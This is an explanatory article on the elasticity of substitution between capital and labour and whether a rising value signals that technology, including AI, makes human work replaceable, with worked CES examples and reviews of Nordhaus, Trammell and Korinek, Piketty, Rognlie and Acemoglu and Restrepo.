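# The elasticity of substitution as a measure of how replaceable technology makes labour

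## What the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers swap one input for another when their relative price changes. The elasticity between labour and machines is high if firms can easily replace workers with machines when wages rise, and zero if every machine needs its own operator whatever the wage. Economists write it as σ (sigma) and have used it since the 1930s to study how national income divides between workers and the owners of capital. Some now read a rise in σ, especially a rise past one, as a sign that technology is making human work replaceable. Others hold that machines can displace people without σ changing, or that a few tasks only people can do will keep limiting everything else.

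### Isoquants and relative prices

A production function gives the most output a producer can get from given quantities of inputs. The simplest useful one has two inputs, labour L and capital K, and one output Y. A warehouse that has to ship a thousand parcels a day, for example, might use forty packers and a few trolleys, ten packers and a lot of conveyor belt, or many mixes in between. On a graph with labour on the horizontal axis and capital on the vertical axis, the mixes that yield exactly a thousand parcels form a curve called an isoquant. Its steepness at any point is the amount of capital the warehouse must add to replace one hour of labour.

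The manager's choice of point depends on prices. If an hour of labour costs thirty times as much as an hour of conveyor, replacing labour saves money as long as fewer than thirty conveyor-hours make up for each hour of labour removed. The manager stops when it takes exactly thirty. A cost-minimising firm therefore ends up where the slope of the isoquant equals w/r, the wage divided by the rental price of capital.

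That rental price (or user cost) is the cost of using a unit of capital for a period. Most firms own their machines, so economists have to calculate it. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, its owner could earn 5% a year on the money elsewhere, the machine loses 10% of its value a year to wear, and the price of such machines is falling by 3% a year. Using it for a year then costs roughly $18,000. Knoblach and Stöckl (2019) point out in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor* that published statistics seldom contain this figure. One common remedy is to divide the output left after wages by the capital stock. That remainder also includes any monopoly profit, so r is usually the less reliable part of the price ratio.

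With these pieces the definition is short:

σ = change in ln(K/L) ÷ change in ln(w/r), along one isoquant

A small change in a natural logarithm is almost equal to a percentage change, so σ is roughly the percentage by which the capital-labour ratio rises when wages rise by one per cent relative to the rental price of capital, with output and technology fixed.

The elasticity also describes the shape of the isoquant. On a sharply bent isoquant, the slope changes a great deal over a short stretch, so even a large change in relative prices moves the firm only a little way along it. On a nearly straight one, a small change in prices moves the firm a long way. Fonseca, in *The Elasticity of Substitution*, credits the economist Abba Lerner with noticing this link to curvature in 1933. Geometric curvature is not quite a suitable measure, though, because it depends on units. Counting labour in days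 instead of hours changes how sharply the curve bends on the page. A ratio of two percentages does not depend on units, and John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen gave this reason for preferring it in 1934, in a passage that Stern (2008) quotes in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*.

Hicks introduced the concept in "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of *The Theory of Wages* (1932), to help answer whether economic progress raises or lowers labour's share of national income. His formula was σ = (F_K × F_L) ÷ (Y × F_KL), where Y is output, F_K and F_L are the marginal products of capital and labour (the extra output from one more unit of each), and F_KL is the amount by which an extra unit of capital raises the marginal product of labour. If one more machine makes workers much more productive, F_KL is large and σ is small. Joan Robinson reached the idea independently in *The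 Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933), and her version, which uses percentage changes along an isoquant, is the one in general use today. According to Knoblach and Stöckl, the two definitions coincide when there are only two inputs, doubling both inputs doubles output, and markets are perfectly competitive.

### The CES production function

Nothing obliges σ to be the same everywhere on an isoquant. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published a production function in which it is, and Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, describes the effect on economic research as immediate. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. In its plainest form the function is:

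Y = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter α, between zero and one, sets how much weight capital carries relative to labour. The formula has three well-known special cases, depending on σ. As σ falls to zero, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry, so the isoquant is L-shaped and the mix of inputs does not respond to wages. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), which was the standard choice before 1961 because it keeps the division of income constant, as it seemed to be in national data for many rich countries. As σ grows without limit, the isoquant becomes a straight line and the inputs become perfect substitutes. A machine can then do exactly what some fixed number of workers can do, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper.

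### Why one is the dividing line

Under the CES function, a cost-minimising firm chooses a capital-labour ratio proportional to (w/r)^σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the rental price of capital, the firm raises its capital-labour ratio by about 5% when σ is 0.5, by 10% when σ is 1, and by about 15% when σ is 1.5.

Labour's income relative to capital's is wL/rK, which equals the price ratio w/r divided by the capital-labour ratio K/L. If an hour of work becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, the firm uses fewer hours per unit of capital. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the reduction in hours is too small to offset the higher wage, and labour's relative income rises by about 5%. When σ is 1, the two effects cancel. When σ is 1.5, the reduction in hours outweighs the higher wage, and labour's relative income falls by about 5%. If labour began with 60% of all income,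 its share would become about 61%, 60% and 59% in the three cases. In general, labour's relative income changes by roughly (1 − σ) times the percentage change in relative wages, so a wage increase raises it when σ is below one and lowers it when σ is above one.

Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. The labels describe how a wage rise changes the split of income between labour and capital. The term "gross complements" misleads many newcomers, because firms replace labour with capital in both cases. With σ at 0.5, some warehouse packers still lose their jobs when wages rise, if output stays the same.

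Hicks started from quantities instead of prices, asking who gains as capital accumulates. The same rule, stated in quantities, is that an input that grows faster than the other raises its share of income if σ is above one and lowers it if σ is below one. Hicks also argued that, with technology fixed, more of one input always raises the combined income of the other inputs, a point that discussions of replaceable labour often leave out. So when σ is above one, capital accumulation raises both total income and capital's share of it, and wages still rise.

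If σ is one or below, the formula gives zero output without labour, however many machines there are. If σ is above one, capital alone can produce something. With σ at 2 and α at 0.4, for example, each unit of capital yields 0.16 units of output without any workers. The marginal product of capital also no longer falls toward zero as capital accumulates, and arguments about growth without labour start from this result. But this is an extrapolation, because nobody has observed an economy without workers. A σ that fits small movements around today's mix of inputs describes such an economy only if the elasticity is the same at every mix.

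Hicks did not expect the elasticity of substitution, σ, to be constant. He argued that without invention, an economy uses up the best openings for capital first, so σ must eventually fall as capital accumulates. Later economists wrote production functions in which σ varies along the isoquant. *Normalizing VES production functions*, by Del Río and Rebelo, sets out versions in which σ rises with the capital-labour ratio and others in which it falls. If production works like that, measured σ can rise merely because an economy has moved to another part of the same curve.

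### Sliding, shifting and flattening

The warehouse can end up with fewer packers and more machinery for different reasons. One is that wages rise and the manager orders more of the conveyor already in the catalogue. The warehouse then moves along an unchanged isoquant, and σ measures how far it moves.

Now suppose instead that wages stay the same and somebody invents a conveyor that does twice the work of the old one. This is technical change, and the usual way to write it is to attach an efficiency term to each input:

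Y = [α(A_K × K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)(A_L × L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A rise in A_K makes each unit of capital more effective, and a rise in A_L does the same for labour. Economists call technical change biased when it alters the relative demand for labour and capital at given prices. Hicks had already classified inventions on this principle. A labour-saving invention raises the marginal product of capital proportionally more than that of labour, a capital-saving one does the reverse, and a neutral one raises both in the same proportion. A labour-saving invention always lowers labour's share at a given mix of inputs, but it lowers the wage only if the bias outweighs the general gain in productivity.

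Which way a given improvement is biased depends on σ. If A_K doubles while the quantities of capital and labour stay the same, the wage doubles relative to the rental price of capital when σ is 0.5, because better machines act like more machines and the people to run them become scarce. When σ is 1.5, the relative wage falls by about a fifth, and when σ is one it does not change. Better machines therefore reduce the relative demand for labour only when σ is above one. Similarly, when σ is below one, making workers more productive lowers their share of income. An invention can also change the weight α directly, which is roughly how this formula represents the transfer of a whole task from people to machines.

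An invention can change the elasticity of substitution, σ, without changing a firm's current costs or staffing. Suppose a warehouse installs a packing line that costs the same as the old one and ships the same thousand parcels with the same crew, but can also run with two people or with twelve. When wages next rise, the warehouse can replace workers more easily than it could with the old line. In *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, Feder (2025) uses the isoquant to distinguish this kind of change from others. A neutral invention shifts the whole curve toward the origin, a biased one rotates it, and one that makes inputs more interchangeable reduces its curvature.

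Hicks drew the boundary between substitution and technical change differently. In *The Theory of Wages*, substitution included firms adopting methods they already knew, consumers buying more of the goods that need little labour, and the search for new methods prompted by more expensive labour. He counted a new method as an increase in σ if it would have been unprofitable at the old prices. An invention that would have been profitable even at those prices counted as more than that, and he called the labour-saving inventions of this kind "the only kind which are really dangerous to the real income of labour". Under this definition, a high σ reduces labour's share of income without reducing its pay. Claims about σ in the older literature may therefore cover inventions that a modern economist would count as technical change.

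σ for a whole economy can differ from σ inside any firm because consumers can switch between products. Even if bakers and weavers couldn't change their methods at all, more expensive labour would raise the price of whichever product used more of it, buyers would switch to the other, and the economy's capital-labour ratio would rise. Knoblach and Stöckl call the figure that combines substitution by firms and consumers the aggregate elasticity, and add that institutions also influence what researchers estimate.

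The effects of substitution and invention on income shares are easy to confuse, as an early calculation by Hicks shows. He used figures from the statistician Arthur Bowley, in which the share of home-produced British income going to property fell from about 34% in 1880 to about 31% in 1913. Capital had probably grown faster than labour in those years, so Hicks concluded that σ must have been somewhat below one. That follows if inventions were neutral on balance, but if they saved capital, the same figures are compatible with a σ above one.

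### Comparing two values of σ

Statements such as "with a higher σ, wages would have grown more slowly" compare two production functions, and the plain CES formula makes such comparisons unreliable. In an economy with four units of capital per unit of labour and α at 0.4, capital receives 14% of income if σ is 0.5 and 51% if σ is 1.5. This difference comes from the choice of units. If machines are counted in sets of four, the same economy has one unit of capital per unit of labour, and capital's share is 40% under both values of σ.

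The remedy is normalisation: fix a starting point that both functions share, and let them differ only as the economy moves away from it. In terms of a baseline with capital K₀, labour L₀, output Y₀ and capital share π₀, the formula becomes:

Y = Y₀ × [π₀(K/K₀)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−π₀)(L/L₀)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Every term is now a ratio, so units drop out, and isoquants with different σ touch at the baseline without crossing. De La Grandville and Klump (2000), in *Economic Growth and the Elasticity of Substitution*, used this to compare economies that differ only in σ. Their basic result is that a higher σ gives more output at every capital-labour ratio except the baseline, where it makes no difference. Irmen and Klump (2007) restate this result in *Factor Substitution, Income Distribution, and Growth in a Generalized Neoclassical Model*.

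Doubling the capital stock while labour stays the same, from a baseline in which capital receives 40% of income, gives these figures:

| σ | Output | Wage | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25% | +56% | 25% |
| 1 | +32% | +32% | 40% |
| 1.5 | +35% | +22% | 46% |
| infinite | +40% | no change | 57% |

The table is probably the clearest way to see in what sense σ measures how replaceable labour is. When machines can replace workers more easily, extra machines add more to output and less to wages. The wage does not fall at any value of σ, since technology is the same before and after. All four rows would be identical if the capital stock had not doubled, so a rise in σ changes incomes only when the mix of inputs also changes. Irmen and Klump show that a rise in σ raises capital's share when capital per worker is above the baseline and lowers it when capital per worker is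 below, so it favours whichever input has become relatively plentiful.

The economist chooses the baseline, and the result depends on that choice. Researchers usually use sample averages, and Del Río and Rebelo warn that applied work must set the baseline carefully.

### What the other input can be

The elasticity of substitution can be defined for any two inputs, not only for labour and capital as a whole. Statisticians count office blocks, lorries and servers all as capital, but there is no reason to expect them to replace workers equally well. Economists can instead measure σ between labour and industrial robots, software or energy. Labour economists also use the formula for two kinds of worker, such as graduates and non-graduates. In that case w/r becomes the ratio of their wages, and σ helps to explain pay inequality.

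Firms rent computing power by the hour, so its rental price is on a price list, while a lathe's has to be guessed. The rental price of software is hard to estimate, because much of its cost lies in writing it and fitting it to the firm, and it loses value through obsolescence more than wear. Each pair of inputs has its own σ, so a high σ between computing power and translators would be little guide to the σ between nurses and hospital equipment. With three or more inputs, one must also decide whether the others stay fixed while the pair adjusts, and the single definition splits into several, of which Stern lists ten.

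## The view that a rising elasticity shows labour becoming replaceable

Several growth economists treat a σ of one as the point past which an economy no longer depends on its workers. They argue that when σ is below one, the supply of labour limits output however many machines there are, while above one machines can keep adding to output on their own. On this view, if technology raised σ from below one to above it, the rise would show that human work was no longer indispensable.

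### The ceiling that labour sets

In an example economy, one unit of labour and one unit of capital produce one unit of output, and capital receives a third of income. The capital stock then grows to 100 while labour and technology stay the same. Capital, labour and output all start at one, which normalises the CES formula, so results for different values of σ are comparable.

With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (1/(3K) + 2/3). As capital grows, the capital term, 1/(3K), shrinks toward zero, but the labour term stays at two thirds, so output can never exceed 1.5. With 100 units of capital, output is 1.49, another machine adds almost nothing to it, and workers receive 99.5% of income.

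With σ at 2, the formula becomes Y = (√K/3 + 2/3)². The labour term is still two thirds, but the capital term now grows without limit as capital increases. Output reaches 16 and labour's share falls to 16.7%. Without any labour, the machines would still produce about 11.

| σ | Output | Wage | Labour's share | Output with no workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 99.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.64 | 3.09 | 66.7% | 0 |
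| 1.25 | 7.69 | 3.41 | 44.3% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 2.67 | 16.7% | 11.1 |
| infinite | 34.0 | 0.67 | 2.0% | 33.3 |

Comparing a σ of 0.5 with a σ of 2 makes the change at one look more abrupt than it is. The ceiling on output is 1.5 when σ is 0.5, but about 38 when σ is 0.9. After a hundredfold increase in capital, output is 3.6 with σ at 0.9, still far below the ceiling, compared with 4.6 with σ at 1 and 5.8 with σ at 1.1. With σ at 1.25 there is no ceiling, yet an economy with that much capital would lose about 95% of its output without workers. Whether σ is above or below one determines what happens if capital accumulates for ever, but over a few decades its distance from one matters more.

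A σ above one is also not enough for growth without labour, because machines wear out. Suppose an economy owns capital worth three years of output and capital receives a third of income, roughly as in a rich country. An extra unit of capital then yields about 11% a year. Even if σ became infinite, so that this yield never fell, an economy that invested a quarter of what its machines produced would add only 2.8% a year to its capital stock before wear. If 5% of the stock wears out each year, the stock shrinks. Growth without labour therefore needs both a high σ and either much cheaper or better machines or a much higher rate of saving.

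### Wages when labour is replaceable

When capital grows a hundredfold, the wage in this economy rises from 0.67 to 2.67 if σ is 2, but only to 1.49 if σ is 0.5, so the workers whom machines can more easily replace end up better paid. When capital merely doubled, in the previous section's table, the wage rose most at the lowest σ, because labour was scarce and output was not yet close to its ceiling. After the hundredfold increase, workers in the σ = 0.5 economy receive nearly all of the output, but output has hardly grown. The wage is highest when σ is near 1.25 and declines at higher values, until under perfect substitution workers gain nothing from the extra capital. Being easier to replace therefore reduces workers' share of the gains without necessarily lowering their wage.

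A wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour, so it can rise while the share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) use this identity in *Resolving the automation paradox* to prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling both inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. If labour's actual share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises output by enough to raise the wage. They fitted a CES function to American data for 1954 to 2019 and to shorter series for eleven other industrialised countries, and concluded that labour's share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. They estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of American real wage growth over those 65 years.

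This supports the general point, but it is not evidence about a rising σ. Autor and Kausik estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, and labour's share falls in their calculation because the weight on capital rises while σ stays the same. The calculation also has the weakness described in the previous section. They use the CES formula without normalising it, so their estimate of how wages respond contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, in dollars or euros. If they instead measured capital in units equal to the amount used in an average hour of work, that logarithm would be zero, and the same equation would imply that wages fall in proportion to labour's share. This objection does not affect the theorem, but it makes the finding that workers in all twelve countries would gain from a smaller labour share much less secure.

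Autor and Kausik add that if firms' market power lowers labour's share, output does not rise to compensate and wages fall.

### Nordhaus's model of a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus built the best-known model in which σ determines whether computers become the main source of economic growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines a singularity as a boundary past which improvements in computing make growth accelerate sharply. The model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which means computers, software and similar goods. Nordhaus assumed that the amount of labour is constant, that people save a constant fraction of output, and that information capital becomes 10% more effective every year. He set σ at 1.25.

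Output then grows according to a simple rule:

growth of output = κ × (growth of capital's effectiveness + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − κ) × growth of labour

Here κ is capital's share of income. If σ is below one, κ shrinks toward zero, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference to growth. If σ is exactly one and κ is one third, 10% annual progress gives steady growth of 5% a year. If σ is above one, κ rises toward one, so each year's improvement adds more to growth than the last. Because the economy also invests its growing output in more information capital, the growth rate keeps climbing.

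In his simulation, growth becomes extremely fast only after about 70 years, because κ moves slowly when σ is only a little above one. With σ at 1.25, capital's income relative to labour's grows a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If effective capital grows by 15% a year, that ratio rises by 3% a year. The ratio must rise eightfold for capital's share to go from one third to 80%, which takes about 70 years at that pace. In the simulation, economic growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. Wages accelerate too, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, although labour's share of income is close to zero.

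Treating all workers as one input hides which workers would lose. Nordhaus also considered an economy in which unskilled workers are perfect substitutes for information capital and skilled workers are imperfect ones. The unskilled wage then falls in step with the price of computing, while the skilled wage rises rapidly. He compared the unskilled to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once and were no longer in demand once calculating machines arrived. He allowed that computers could instead replace doctors and lecturers first. If the skilled then moved into unskilled jobs, everyone would be in the same position and pay would be more equal.

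In his model, Nordhaus counted every input other than information capital as labour, including buildings and ordinary machinery. A σ above one is therefore a strong condition, because it means that computing can replace nearly everything else used in production, not only office workers.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus then looked for signs that the American economy was on this path. One of his tests concerned demand. If consumers shift their spending toward goods whose prices fall fast, growth rises toward the rate of the fast-improving industries, though it never explodes. The other six concerned production. His results in 2015 were these:

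| Test | What he found for the United States | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does spending shift toward goods with falling prices? | Spending shifted slightly toward goods with rising prices, which took about 0.1 points a year off consumption growth | Negative |
| Is productivity growth accelerating? | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | It had risen by up to half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
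| Are capital goods getting cheaper, relative to wages, at a faster rate? | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Is the capital stock growing much faster than output? | It had fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a growing part of all capital? | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% of the stock in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, more than 100 years away |
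| Is wage growth accelerating? | It was 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Two of the seven tests were positive, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way by 2014, but weaker evidence about timing. His estimate of a century comes from extending recent trends in a straight line, which leaves out the acceleration that the model is meant to describe. The data also end before the recent advances in AI.

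None of the seven tests measured σ, even though Nordhaus called substitution between information and other inputs the key question. In a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017), he made a σ above one between capital and labour the first of six tests. He also dropped the tests on wages and on the price of capital goods, and added one for unmeasured productivity growth. He judged the evidence on σ ambiguous, writing that "the data speak softly if at all" on this parameter. His own estimates for American business depended on what he assumed about technical change. When he assumed it was neutral, σ was 0.93 for 1948–1965 and 1.19 for 1965–2014, an apparent rise past one. When he allowed for a steady bias, the estimates were 0.48 and 0.83, so σ still rose but stayed below one.

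The published article, Nordhaus (2021), also lists six indicators, beginning with gross substitution between capital and labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) adapts the list for monthly monitoring but omits that indicator because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain.

### Machines that build machines

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek take the present σ to be one or less. Labour is then the scarce input, because capital accumulates as output grows and the number of workers does not, so inventors gain most by making workers more productive. Workers' productivity in rich countries has grown about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Korinek call AI "transformative" if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital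 alone can drive growth.

They start with perfect substitution, where Y = AK + BL. Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is the output of one worker. Unless A or the saving rate is very low, the number of machines grows exponentially even if A stays constant, and labour's share falls to zero. If A rises, the growth rate also rises, so the number of machines might double one year and triple the next.

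This kind of growth requires a high σ only in the production of capital goods. Suppose robots can build robots unaided, but making consumer goods still takes labour and capital with σ at one. Consumption then grows rapidly, and labour's share of income in the consumer goods sector stays constant. If σ in that sector is below one, the need for labour continues to limit how fast consumption grows. Trammell and Korinek set the constant-share case aside because it needs a σ of exactly one. Still, the case means an average σ for the whole economy could fail to show the change that matters most for growth.

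They reach no general answer on wages. If machines are imperfect substitutes for people and doubling all inputs doubles output, more capital raises wages, as in the hundredfold example. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Immigrants with exactly the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once investment catches up, while immigrants with different skills raise existing workers' total pay, though workers in some occupations lose.

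Better robots can lower wages by drawing investment away from workers. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two ways of producing the same good, one with robots alone and one with workers and ordinary equipment. When robots become more efficient, investors move money from workers' equipment into robots until both earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. If equipment receives a third of the income in the workers' sector, doubling robot efficiency lowers the wage by about 29%. If robot efficiency grows by 10% a year, workers' own productivity in that sector has to grow by more than 5% a year for wages to rise. This is consistent with Hicks's rule that more capital raises the income of the other inputs, which applies only when technology is fixed.

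Another of their models bears on how much today's σ can tell us about the future. In it, robots that can do all human work already exist but are expensive. At first nobody builds them, and the economy behaves as if σ were one. As ordinary capital accumulates, wages rise until a robot costs less than the labour it replaces. If equipment receives a third of income and a robot worker costs $1 million, this happens when capital per worker reaches $500,000. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin. The change requires no new invention at that moment, and an economist who estimated σ just before it would have found nothing unusual. The model assumes that such robots are possible at some price, which is the point in dispute.

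Natural resources could hold growth back even if labour did not. If some resource in fixed supply has a σ below one with everything else, it eventually limits output, and its owners receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think such a strict limit is unlikely to bind soon, since natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that share is not clearly rising. They instead assume a σ of one between land and everything else. Growth then settles at a steady rate, which automation raises more than tenfold if land's share is 5%. Wages do worse than in the version without land, because workers share a fixed amount of land with a growing number of machines.

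Nordhaus ties runaway growth to gross substitution between capital and labour, as do Trammell and Korinek. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does not assume gross substitution. In its model, capital and labour may be complements at any given moment, but as data accumulates, machines can do more and more tasks, and capital comes to dominate production. Growth without labour might therefore occur even if σ does not rise at a given level of automation.

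### Complements in the past, substitutes in the future

If σ above one is the condition for replaceable labour, it matters whether σ has already been above one. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that it had. Wealth had grown relative to income in rich countries and the return on wealth had fallen, but by proportionally less, so capital's share of income had risen. With only two inputs and no bias in technical change, this requires a σ above one. Semieniuk (2016), in *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution*, reports that Piketty put σ between 1.3 and 1.6.

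Semieniuk also quotes an earlier paper in which Piketty and Gabriel Zucman guessed that σ was "possibly much less than 1 in the 18th-19th centuries" and well above one in the twentieth and twenty-first. They reasoned that capital can replace labour more easily in a diversified economy, where it can take many forms. In a farming economy, extra capital is mostly extra land, which quickly loses value if there is nobody to work it. This is perhaps the clearest historical statement of the view that σ rises as technology makes labour replaceable, though they offered their discussion as exploratory.

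In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. They think capital and labour have been gross complements all along. Hammers lose value when there are too few people to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. This has kept inequality from compounding. One of their reasons is the kind of technology people have chosen to develop. If an economy has a thousand robots and a hundred equivalent workers, making the robots 1% better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. Yet most inventions save labour, which suggests that producers are short of labour.

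They also cite the growth record. If σ had been well above one for centuries, capital accumulation could have sustained growth by itself, and every technical advance could have permanently raised the growth rate. But growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady. This argument is strongest against a σ far above one, because an economy with σ slightly above one would behave for a long time much like an economy with σ slightly below one, as the hundredfold example showed.

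Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this pattern because machines would stay useful however many there were. Capital's share of income would rise toward 100%, and income would come to be distributed much like wealth. The US Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero to one, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow further because the rich save more and have access to better investments, and they see a progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only remedy. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, bringing in equipment for workers who have too little of it.

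Trammell and Patel say their conclusion would change if AI raised productivity enormously but some important goods still needed people, because demand for labour would then rise sharply and labour's share of income could increase. Their forecast therefore depends on automation being complete, and a σ below one today is not evidence against it.

Estimates that σ was above one in the past are also open to question because they depend on what counts as capital. Piketty measures capital as the market value of all non-human assets, including homes and land. Semieniuk points out that this value can rise with nothing added to production. If the return on assets in general falls from 6% to 5%, land that earns the same rent becomes worth 20% more. Semieniuk's own estimates cast doubt on a σ above one even with Piketty's data.

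Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, raised a different difficulty. Piketty was concerned with net income, which is what remains after replacing worn-out capital, whereas most estimates of σ refer to gross output. The distinction changes the value of σ. Subtracting depreciation reduces the marginal product of capital, in the numerator of Hicks's formula, by a larger proportion than output, in the denominator, and leaves the other terms unchanged. The result is:

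net σ = gross σ × (capital's share of net income ÷ capital's share of gross income)

Suppose capital receives 35% of gross output and depreciation takes 15%. Capital's share of net income is then 20/85, or about 24%. The net σ is about two thirds of the gross one, so a gross σ of 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation, becomes a net σ of 0.84. Extra saving would then increase capital's share of gross output but reduce its share of the income that people can spend. Piketty's account requires a gross σ of about 1.5, which Rognlie considers out of line with most of the evidence.

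The gross σ is the better guide to whether jobs are replaceable, because it describes how easily a firm can use machines instead of workers, while the net σ describes who ends up with the income. The two differ most for assets that wear out or go out of date quickly. Rognlie notes that in an industry that runs on short-lived software, capital can take a large share of gross income but a small share of net income, because most of the proceeds go to the engineers who keep rewriting the software.

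Rognlie also found that the long-run increase in capital's net share in the seven largest advanced economies came entirely from housing. The share fell from 1948 until the 1970s and then recovered. Over the long run, housing's contribution rose from about 3% of income to 9%, while the rest of the private sector's fell from 23% to 20%. He attributes much of the change to scarcer land and more expensive building, which raised rents by more than enough to offset the smaller quantity of housing. Higher rents increase capital's share of income without machines taking over workers' jobs, so they are not a sign that labour became easier to replace.

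## The view that machines replace labour without changing the elasticity

Nordhaus's model, like many others, treats automation as capital becoming more effective, and σ then determines how much labour the better capital replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, object that this leaves out what distinguishes automation from other progress, namely that machines start doing tasks that only people could do before. In their account, σ describes how firms respond to prices, and a machine that becomes able to do somebody's job can displace people whether σ is high or low, without necessarily changing σ.

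Acemoglu and Restrepo begin with how better capital affects wages in an ordinary production function. If the quantities of capital and labour are fixed, making every machine 1% more effective raises the wage by capital's share of income divided by σ. With capital's share at 35% and σ at 0.7, that is 0.5%. Making every worker 1% more effective also raises the wage by 0.5% with these figures. It would lower the wage only if σ were smaller than capital's share. They take 0.5 to 1 as the range most estimates support. In that range neither kind of progress lowers wages, and better capital cannot reduce labour's share. Yet their own research had found that industrial robots reduced both jobs and pay in the parts of the United States that used them most.

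### Building output from tasks

In their alternative, producing anything requires many tasks. A restaurant meal needs someone or something to take the order, chop, cook, serve and wash up. Acemoglu and Restrepo suppose a continuous range of tasks, numbered here from 0 to 1, and combine them with a CES formula:

Y = [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the amount of task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. In this formula σ is the cross-task elasticity, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is low in a restaurant, because extra chopping does not make up for unwashed plates.

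Machines can do every task up to a boundary I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. As long as machines are cheaper than people, firms use them wherever they can. To keep the algebra short, suppose that one unit of capital or of labour produces one unit of any task it can do. Automated tasks are then all alike, so firms spread their capital evenly and each one gets K/I. Each of the other tasks gets L/(1−I) of labour. Putting these amounts into the formula gives:

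Y = [I × (K/I)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−I) × (L/(1−I))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Collecting the powers of I and of 1−I turns this into:

Y = [I^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−I)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the CES function again, with I^(1/σ) and (1−I)^(1/σ) in place of the weights α and 1−α. Acemoglu and Restrepo derive a more general version with the same form, in which people and machines are better at some tasks than at others. The elasticity between capital and labour for the whole economy equals the cross-task elasticity. Although a machine can replace a person one for one in any automated task, firms have already handed those tasks to machines completely, so when wages rise a little, firms can only use more of the tasks machines do and less of the others.

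### Moving the boundary

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the economy has one unit of capital and one of labour. The formula reduces to Y = 1 ÷ (I² + (1−I)²), where I is the share of tasks done by machines. When I is 0.3, output is 1.72 and workers receive 84% of it, so the wage is 1.46. If new machines then replace people in another fifth of all tasks, I rises to 0.5. Output rises to 2, but labour's share falls to 50% and the wage falls to 1, even though σ is still 0.5.

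The boundary appears only in the weights, so moving it cannot change σ. It also lowers labour's share whatever σ is:

| σ | Output | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 → 2 | 84% → 50% | 1.46 → 1 |
| 1 | 1.84 → 2 | 70% → 50% | 1.29 → 1 |
| 2 | 1.92 → 2 | 60% → 50% | 1.16 → 1 |

With equal amounts of capital and labour, the three economies coincide at I = 0.5. The size of the gaps between the rows depends on that equality, but labour's share falls at any σ and with any quantities of capital and labour.

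The wage is less predictable, because automation affects it in two opposite ways. It makes production cheaper and raises output, which increases demand for the tasks people still do (Acemoglu and Restrepo's "productivity effect"). It also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks (the "displacement effect"). In the economy with σ at 0.5, the wage is 1 when nothing is automated, rises to 1.46 when machines do about 29% of the tasks, and falls back to 1 when they do half. The example therefore started almost exactly where further automation begins to lower the wage. At that point a unit of labour costs more than five times as much as a unit of capital, so automating a task saves a lot. By I = 0.5 the two cost the same, so automating one more task saves nothing.

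Acemoglu and Restrepo consider "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to adopt, more dangerous to wages than brilliant ones. They calculate that if σ is 0.7 and people and machines are equally productive at every task, automation lowers wages whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, a range that includes the American figure of about 3.

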